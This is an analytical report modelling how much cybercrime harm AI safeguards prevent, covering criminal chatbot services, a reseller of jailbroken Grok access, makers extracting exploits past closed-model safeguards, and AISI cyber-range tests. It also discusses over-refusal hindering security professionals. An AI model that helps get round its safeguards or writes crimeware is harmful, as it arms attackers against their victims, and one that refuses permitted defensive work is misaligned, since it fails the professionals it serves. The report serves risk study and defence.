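A maker who can't get past one company's safeguards might pay for an AI service advertised to criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 such services in 2023, but only 14 were commercial products, which the team found by searching 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were chatbots set up on two public hosting platforms. The team counted a hosted chatbot as malicious if its description suggested harmful intent and at least one of three replies to a harmful request was usable.

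The commercial services cost up to $199 a month, which the paper compares favorably with the price of traditional malware, citing a $399 worm. But customers still have to turn the AI's replies into a working program. Ready-made malware could also be much cheaper than that worm. Its median price was $5.45 in van Wegberg and colleagues' older data.

The researchers counted 84 cryptocurrency payments to one service, worth more than $28,000 over about two months. When they paid for the service themselves, they never received access, and other customers reported the same. Its revenue is therefore evidence that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but it doesn't establish that they received one. Two more services also took the researchers' money and delivered nothing.

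The team obtained nine services, and a few produced malicious code that compiled and that antivirus scanners missed. By March 2024, only four of the nine were still available. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models behind them.

Advertisements in 2026 cover a wide range of prices, and buyers have as much reason as ever to distrust them. Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, reports an $8 subscription to an uncensored model. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI-powered crime tools on the dark web. Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

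Analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University got a rare look at one of these advertised tools through its leaked source code. They found an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act like an AI without restrictions. It answered questions using public articles about security. The advertised features for scanning networks and generating self-changing viruses did not exist, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). More than 4,000 people had registered but only about 200 had paid, so an estimate based on registrations would have put the number of paying customers about 20 times too high.

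Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that another service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's AI company. The uncensored service mentioned earlier, which Sophos describes in *Devil's advocate?*, was apparently more useful because it could generate malware.

Criminal AI services add little to the baseline beyond the models they run on. If a service runs an open-weight model, a competent maker could download the same model for free. An estimate that counts both the service and its model counts the same substitute twice.

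### Tools that had no equivalent before

Most of this evidence suggests that AI has added little to what criminals already had. That conclusion could go out of date quickly, because the evidence comes from a period when models mostly helped people make familiar kinds of software. If a newer model can produce something that only a few experts could make before, customers may have no substitute for it.

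Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly models are improving. In these tests, a model tries to take over a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, by itself. AISI's hardest range has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded on this range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary customers couldn't expect the same help.

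In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released that spring exceeded the trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Even at the February rate, models at the end of 2026 could complete tasks more than ten times as long as models could in June 2025, when Unit 42's records end.

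The best models are also much better at writing exploits than the open-weight alternatives were in the summer. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, reported asking models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained full control of the targeted software on 20 of the 41 on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 never did. A maker who got one of those exploits past a closed model's safeguards in July would have had something to sell that Kimi K3 could not have produced.

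But buyers may not need anything so advanced. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that flaws several years old were "keeping attackers well fed" and that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not visibly increased. Recorded Future found in *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) that AI mostly added to established methods of attack. An attacker who can already break into more companies than they have time to extort gains little from another exploit.

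The situation may have begun to change in October, when many critical flaws became public within a short time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. But disclosing a flaw allows somebody to patch it, and Lambert thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working. The disclosures show that the number of known flaws was growing quickly, but not how many attacks used a flaw that criminals couldn't have found without AI.

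Past crimeware is therefore a good guide to the baseline for ransomware, password stealers and phishing kits, which buyers can easily get elsewhere, but a poor one for an exploit that gives access to well-defended targets, particularly if patching blocks the older ways of getting in.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Even if criminals have no equivalent of a tool today, they may get one as soon as an open-weight model can make it. The safeguards built into such models do little to stop them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

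Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 separate tasks and on simulated networks, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro that covers overall ability, not just cybersecurity. The Positive Technologies study gives the widest range.

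In December 2026, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the open-weight Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 separate cyber tasks | 4 |
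| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 5, to the release of the weights |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 |
| Positive Technologies and ITMO | Open-weight models in general | Cyber tasks | 5–13 |

These figures are all estimates, and a single number can hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 completed one of the institute's older simulated networks in one of ten attempts but produced no full exploits in the browser test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on simulated networks don't show whether it has closed the gap in exploit writing. Tools made with an open-weight model also go on sale some time after the model's release, because someone has to build them first.

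Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive abilities out of the wrong hands. The December result supports the prediction that these abilities would spread, but a few months' delay can still be valuable, depending on how quickly the tool becomes outdated.

The table shows how much of a tool's lifetime harm comes before an open-weight model replaces it, under invented assumptions. A maker gets the tool out of a closed model on the day the model is released, buyers have no other substitute, and the open-weight model replaces the tool completely after four or eight months. The exploit loses half its targets every 43 days, as in the earlier illustration, and the ransomware stays equally effective for three years.

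| Tool | Share of harm in the first 4 months | Share of harm in the first 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit that loses half its targets every 43 days | 86% | 98% |
| Ransomware that works equally well for three years | 11% | 22% |

A four-month lead therefore covers most of the exploit's useful life, so blocking the exploit could prevent most of the harm it would have done. The same lead covers only a small part of the ransomware's harm, even on the generous assumption that buyers had no other ransomware to choose from. The lead is also longest for a tool made on release day, and a maker who starts three months later may have only a month's lead.

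### Entering the baseline as a range

Let b be the share of a tool's harm that its users would have done anyway with the best substitute. If b is 0, they would have done none of it. If b is 100%, the tool makes no difference. Then

harm prevented by safeguards = (harm without safeguards − harm with safeguards) × (1 − b)

In the earlier example with 100 makers, the resale formula gave $5 million of harm without safeguards and about $2 million with them, a difference of about $3 million. If b is 50%, the safeguards prevent only $1.5 million of harm, and if b is 95%, they prevent only $150,000. A single guess in between would not show this tenfold range.

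The subtraction changes the amount of harm that safeguards prevent. It does not change the percentage by which they cut the harm the model adds, which is still 61% in this example, as long as b is the same with and without them. The amount matters when a company weighs the safeguards against the inconvenience to legitimate users.

No study has measured b, so the ranges below are invented, although the evidence guided the choice. They apply to the same $3 million.

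| Tool | Range for b | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware similar to what is already on sale | 80–100% | $0–600,000 |
| Exploit for a flaw that is already public | 30–90% | $300,000–2.1 million |
| Exploit that only the newest closed models can write | 0–20% | $2.4–3 million |

The top of a range for b should assume that nearly every disappointed buyer quickly finds a good replacement, and the bottom should assume that most of them either give up or do much less damage with what they find. If both ends lead to the same decision, the exact value of b doesn't matter; otherwise, it is worth looking for better evidence on that type of tool.

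Prices can help narrow the range. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for AI-made sexual images of real people, because a higher price would indicate that safeguards are making the images harder to produce. Similarly, if customers pay far more for a new crimeware tool than for existing ones, they probably expect it to do something the others can't.

The range for b should also account for how many people could supply a substitute, because a substitute can be resold too. For example, if each of 100 programmers has a 1% chance of building an equivalent tool by hand or with an open-weight model, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With 1,000 programmers, it is almost certain. In the resale formula, safeguards looked nearly useless when 1,000 makers were trying to get the same tool out of a model. When that many people want to make a tool, b is also likely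 to be high, so even perfect safeguards might not have prevented much harm.

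## Putting the estimate together and choosing safeguards

A full estimate covers each step from the people who try to make a tool to the last person who attacks someone with it. The three cases below use different formulas because the tool changes hands differently in each. "Without safeguards" means that the AI company neither blocks requests nor watches accounts. Each table gives low, middle and high values and shows which rest on evidence. The last column shows how much harm the safeguards prevent when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

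### A ransomware kit sold as a product

Suppose that several people like GTG-5004, the ransomware seller who relied on Claude, each sell a kit to their own few customers. A second kit then reaches new people, so harm grows with the number of kits:

harm added by the model = makers × chance of success × chance of avoiding detection × users per kit × years of use × yearly harm per user × (1 − b)

Here b is the baseline share, the part of the harm that users would have done anyway. The chance of success without safeguards is 50%, an invented figure.

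| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Harm prevented at low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers who try each year | 5 | 20 | 100 | Invented | $68,000 and $1.35 million |
| Success with safeguards | 1% | 10% | 30% | Invented, guided by safeguard tests | $297,000 and $210,000 |
| Detection before release | 20% | 50% | 80% | Invented, guided by published cases | $252,000 and $288,000 |
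| Active users per kit | 1 | 3 | 100 | Low value estimated from market and police data, others invented | $90,000 and $9 million |
| Years of use | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Invented, guided by LockBit's long use | $135,000 and $810,000 |
| Yearly harm per user | $5,000 | $100,000 | $2.5 million | Low and high values estimated, middle invented | $13,500 and $6.75 million |
| Baseline share (b) | 80% | 90% | 99% | Invented, guided by forum evidence | $540,000 and $27,000 |

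With the middle values and no safeguards, 20 makers produce 10 kits. Thirty people use them and do $3 million of harm, of which the model adds 10%, or $300,000. With safeguards, two makers succeed and the company catches one of them, so one kit goes on sale and the model adds $30,000. The safeguards therefore prevent $270,000 of harm, or 90% of what the model would have added.

The dollar figure depends most, by far, on the number of users and the harm each one does. The low value for harm per user is slightly above the largest ransom that Cisco Talos saw beginners demand, and the high value is about the harm from three successful attacks on medium-sized companies. The strength of the safeguards matters much less. Cutting a maker's chance of success from 10% to 1% would prevent only another $27,000 of harm a year.

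The number of makers is especially hard to estimate. Anthropic analyzed only the 832 banned accounts that had enough detail to study, so the full number was higher. However, one person can have several accounts, and many of these people may not have planned to sell anything.

The estimate is $56 if every input except the two safeguard values is set to the end of its range that prevents the least harm, and $6.75 billion if those inputs are all set to the other end. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the guesses are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the estimate's 90% range still spans a factor of several thousand.

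### An exploit that leaks

In the second case, makers use a new closed model to write an exploit for an unpatched flaw. The first working exploit leaks, and anyone who wants it can have it. Later copies add nothing, so this case uses the resale formula, with q reduced by the chance of detection. The software company releases a patch when the exploit leaks, and people install it gradually.

The most capable closed models fully exploited about half the browser flaws in the UK and US government tests, which supports estimating a 50% chance of success without safeguards.

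| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Harm prevented at low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers who try each year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Invented | $16.7 million and $10,000 |
| Success with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Invented | $16.7 million and $7,000 |
| Detection before release | 10% | 25% | 50% | Invented, guided by estimates for three-day projects | $7.3 million and $10.9 million |
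| Groups that use it | 3 | 10 | 30 | Estimated from Coruna, Babuk and Mirai | $2.5 million and $25.4 million |
| Life, in months at full strength | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Middle value estimated from patching data, others invented | $2.1 million and $25.4 million |
| Monthly harm per group | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | Invented | $850,000 and $84.8 million |
| Baseline share (b) | 0% | 10% | 20% | Invented | $9.4 million and $7.5 million |

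Without safeguards, a leak is almost certain. Ten groups then do $20 million of harm, $18 million of it because of the model. With safeguards, each maker has a 0.75% chance of releasing an exploit undetected, so the chance that at least one of 100 makers does is 53%. The expected harm from the model falls from about $18 million to $9.5 million, a cut of 47%.

Here the cut depends heavily on the strength of the safeguards and the number of makers. It is 93% with 10 makers and less than 0.1% with 1,000. The number of groups and the harm each one does still change the dollar figure, but not these percentages.

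The table leaves out exploits that spread by themselves, such as EternalBlue, which need a separate threat model. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists one by Halstead and Righetti for worms that damage data.

### A fraud service that depends on a hosted model

The third case is a service that sends a request to a hosted model for every victim. Criminals rent it to write messages for scams. A ban stops all its customers at once, but only until the operator finds new accounts:

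harm added by the model = services × share that get started × customers per service × years in business × share of the time running × yearly harm per customer × (1 − b)

Detection before release matters little because the service can be caught at any time. The estimate instead uses the time until the service is detected and the time until the operator returns. Without safeguards, every service starts and runs continuously.

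| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Harm prevented at low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 3 | 10 | 50 | Invented | $510,000 and $8.6 million |
| Share that get started with safeguards | 50% | 80% | 100% | Invented | $3.3 million and $640,000 |
| Days until detection | 1 | 25 | 60 | Middle value estimated from published cases, others invented | $4.8 million and $1.4 million |
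| Days until the operator returns | 1 | 3 | 30 | Invented | $1.4 million and $3.8 million |
| Customers per service | 10 | 100 | 1,800 | High value reported for Kratos, others invented | $170,000 and $30.9 million |
| Years in business | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Invented | $860,000 and $5.1 million |
| Yearly harm per customer | $7,500 | $30,000 | $200,000 | Low value estimated from a service's fees, others invented | $430,000 and $11.4 million |
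| Baseline share (b) | 50% | 80% | 95% | Invented | $4.3 million and $430,000 |

The low value for harm is what the EvilTokens phishing service charged for a first year. Customers who keep paying presumably steal more than that.

Without safeguards, 1,000 customers do $30 million of harm, and the model adds $6 million. With safeguards, eight of the ten services get started and run for 25 days out of every 28. The model then adds $4.3 million, so the safeguards cut the harm it adds by only 29%.

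The number of customers has the largest effect on the dollar figure, but the AI company can't control it. The company can, however, detect the service sooner each time it comes back. Detecting it in one day instead of 25 raises the cut from 29% to 80%.

### How SaferAI's models reach their numbers

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine cyber risk models for SaferAI that are useful for comparison. One covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, and the team shows how it arrived at each number.

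To estimate the number of attackers, the team starts with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. It assumes that 200 of them are groups of about ten people, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% break in through a software flaw. Applying all three percentages leaves about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

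There is little data on failed attacks, so the number of attempts is estimated in several ways. The working hours of a ten-person team suggest about 150 attempts a year. The number of known successes suggests 350, and the number of ransoms needed to keep a team motivated suggests 400. The final estimate is 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete every step, including getting in (60%), running their code (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000: $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, counting victims who pay nothing. The estimate is 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

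At those rates, each member of a team does about $1 million of harm a year, ten times the middle value for a kit user in the first case. A typical kit buyer is probably less capable than a member of an organized team, but nobody has measured the difference. Using the $1 million figure in the first case would raise the estimate of harm prevented from $270,000 to about $2.7 million.

The $102 million estimate assumes a world without useful AI. To estimate what AI adds, the team asked how each number would change if attackers had full access to a model that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for this ransomware scenario. The team also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert for all nine scenarios. A simulation then drew random values from the ranges, which avoids setting every number high or low at once.

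For the AI of late 2025, the estimate of the most likely harm in this scenario, based on the simulated experts' answers, is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The human experts expected AI to add far more harm than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

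The models barely represent resale. In the ransomware model, attackers always get their tools, because ransomware services already supply them. A new AI-made kit can therefore add harm only by increasing the number of teams, the number of attempts they make or their success in later steps. It is uncertain whether a kit would bring in new teams, because the simulated experts disagreed about whether people stay out of ransomware for lack of technical skill or for lack of money, criminal contacts and organization. If technical skill is not the obstacle, a better kit would attract few new attackers.

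SaferAI also uses a world without AI as its baseline, whereas a company choosing safeguards needs to know what attackers would do if only its own model refused to help.

### Errors that spoil an estimate

Counting listings or attempts as attacks tends to produce absurdly high numbers per person. Murray and colleagues found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 affiliates had made them all, each would have made more than 160,000 attempts for a handful of successes. The researchers suspected that such totals counted every phishing email or every scan for weak systems. A count of listings is similarly inflated whenever a seller reposts an advertisement, even if nobody buys anything.

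An estimate that counts the same users twice may give more criminals or more money than the whole market contains. With the high values in the ransomware case and no safeguards, 100 makers produce 50 kits with 100 active users each, or 5,000 users. SaferAI assumed only 3,000 affiliates, so either the AI model has created thousands of new criminals or the estimate has counted many buyers several times. Murray and colleagues checked their own model by scaling its ransom payments up to all affiliates, which gave about $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

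The mistake of treating makers as independent is harder to spot in a total, but test results can reveal it. If testers fail for weeks and then many succeed within a few days, they are probably sharing a method. In the exploit case with 1,000 makers, allowing for a shared jailbreak could change the estimate from a near-certain leak to an unlikely one, even at the same average success rate.

An estimate that ignores substitutes predicts changes that never appear in the total number of attacks, like the wave of bank fraud that security companies expected after the Zeus leak. Insurance claims can also help check an estimate. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* reports that the most prominent AI attacks of early 2026, including a ransomware operation that ran without a human operator, did not affect claims from the insurer's customers. AI was instead making older methods such as phishing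 more effective. The report covers only one insurer's customers for half a year, and a claim may not reveal whether AI helped write the malware. Still, anyone who estimates that AI-made tools already cause enormous new losses should be able to explain why those losses don't appear in Resilience's claims.

### Whether to put the defenses in the model

The fraud case gives some support to a broader objection to per-query safeguards. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, because that depends on how someone will use the reply. A phishing email looks like an ordinary email. The harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model doesn't receive, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write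 any emails.

They conclude that the main defenses should be where the attacks take place. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Tests of models should serve mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outside groups should run these tests, because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it can't fix.

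Narayanan and Kapoor accept that model-level protections such as refusals make sense for a few kinds of content that are harmful in any context. They also think a company that hosts a model can identify misuse afterward more easily than it can prevent it, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. The threat of a ban or prosecution, they think, may also deter some people. But they found little public evidence at the time about how well such monitoring worked.

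Their argument fits the fraud service very well. It also fits much of the ransomware kit, whose parts can look like ordinary software. It is weaker for the exploit, because defenders can't block an attack on an unknown flaw as easily as they can filter a familiar kind of email. They need time to find and patch the flaw, and even safeguards that eventually fail can give them that time.

Suppose 1,000 makers a year try to get the exploit. The safeguards hardly change the chance that it leaks at some point during the year, but they delay the first leak. Each attempt has only a 0.75% chance of success, so the first leak takes 49 days on average. If defenders release a patch on the day the makers start, and the number of vulnerable computers halves every 43 days, the patch reduces the harm by 44%, averaged over short and long delays. Without safeguards, the first leak takes about 18 hours, and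 the same patch reduces the harm by only 1%.

In this example, the safeguards and the patch achieve a lot together, though either alone achieves very little. The benefit depends on defenders finding the right flaw quickly. Releasing the patch may also help some makers succeed sooner, since an AI agent with its safeguards disabled turned 20% of patches into working attacks in the CyberBinGym tests.

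### What further measures would add

The next table starts from the middle estimates for the case with safeguards and shows how much more harm each measure would prevent in a year. The size of each improvement is invented. For blocking and monitoring, the improvement raises the middle estimate to the most protective value in the earlier tables.

| Measure | Ransomware kits | Leaked exploit | Fraud services |
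|---|---|---|---|
| Harm remaining with current safeguards | $30,000 | $9.5 million | $4.3 million |
| Stricter blocking | $27,000 | $8.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Faster or more reliable detection of makers and operators | $18,000 | $2.4 million | $3.1 million |
| A patch on the day makers start trying | – | $7.5 million | – |
| Shared indicators that halve a tool's useful life | $15,000 | $4.8 million | – |
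| Action against sellers that removes half the customers | $15,000 | – | $2.1 million |

The savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

Stricter blocking looks best for the exploit, but it also does the most damage to legitimate work there. If an hour of a security professional's time is worth $100, the benefit of stricter blocking in the ransomware case disappears once it wastes more than 270 hours a year. A precise classifier might stay below that limit, because few people have a legitimate need for a complete ransomware kit, but one that also blocked ordinary encryption code would not. In the exploit case, the limit is about 82,000 hours, which a company with thousands of security customers could exceed if each lost a few days a year.

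Security professionals say that safeguards already interfere substantially with their work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes refusals that delay security teams while they respond to an attack. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), even verified researchers can get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

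TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies toward open-weight models that they run themselves. The AI company then loses the customer and can no longer monitor the work, while a criminal who uses the same open-weight model faces no new obstacle. Security companies also have other reasons to move. Crowdfense, which searches for flaws and writes exploits, told InternetUA that it does this work on its own systems partly to keep the results confidential.

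#### Access for verified users

Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks by treating known defenders differently. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from much the same problem as Narayanan and Kapoor: the text of a request doesn't reveal who wants the answer or why. It proposes that a classifier sort each reply into a risk category and that the system check whether the user has the right credentials for that category, such as confirmed employment at a research institution. Someone without them couldn't get the answer by splitting a question into harmless-looking parts, because the whole specialist subject would be restricted.

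OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the standard model refused a user's request to demonstrate an attack on a published flaw, but wrote the code for a verified defender. It refused to try the attack on a live system, even for the verified defender. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which requires stronger verification, would do that. OpenAI says its safeguards for verified defenders still block work such as stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. In August 2026, OpenAI added new access tiers and a GPT-5.6-Cyber model for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

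Verified access is most useful against exploits, which need specialist knowledge that most customers never ask for. It does less against ransomware built from ordinary programming tasks, since Wybitul's first version of the system would leave general programming open to everyone. It does almost nothing against fraud messages. Wybitul acknowledges that it also puts researchers without an institution at a disadvantage and requires users to give up some privacy.

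Verified accounts can also leak tools. Suppose a company has 10,000 of them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a dishonest owner or a thief releases an exploit. With these invented figures, the chance of at least one release in a year is 63%. Records of who received what would help investigators only after the exploit was out. Each new tier should therefore admit only people whose work needs it, and the most permissive tier should probably stay small.

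#### Early access for defenders

A company can also give defenders a new model first. OpenAI first offered GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to people responsible for critical infrastructure, and Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. If defenders in the 1,000-maker example got the model 30 days before makers did and released the patch on the first day, the reduction in harm would rise from 44% to 65%. The head start without any safeguards would reduce harm by 39%.

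Early access burdens legitimate users less than permanent blocking because the delay is temporary, although defenders outside the chosen group are less prepared in the meantime. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, usually within months, restricting the closed model no longer protects anyone from them. A head start helps little if defenders find flaws but don't get the patches installed. Half of all computers are still vulnerable after 43 days, so faster patching may help as much as a longer head start.

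#### Shared indicators and action against sellers

Sharing indicators, the traces that help security products recognize a tool, hardly interferes with legitimate work. The savings in the table are fairly small for ransomware, because most users would switch to another kit, but much larger for an exploit with no good substitute. Even then, notifying the vendor of the flawed software should come first.

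Action against sellers works best when many customers depend on one operator. With the other inputs to the fraud case at their middle values, a single service with 1,800 customers adds about $7.7 million of harm a year even with safeguards, 1.8 times as much as ten 100-customer services combined. Police and AI companies should therefore target the largest services first, even if smaller ones are easier to catch. They have no comparable option for an exploit that has already leaked, because there is no seller to act against.

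Blocking one AI-made kit achieves little if its buyers can get another, but police can also act against the sellers of the alternatives, whether or not those sellers used AI. Action against sellers is therefore the best option for common crimeware such as ransomware and phishing kits, where b is high and even a perfect safeguard on one model would prevent little harm. It takes longer than a ban and often needs international cooperation, but it doesn't require a model to refuse requests from people defending against these attacks.
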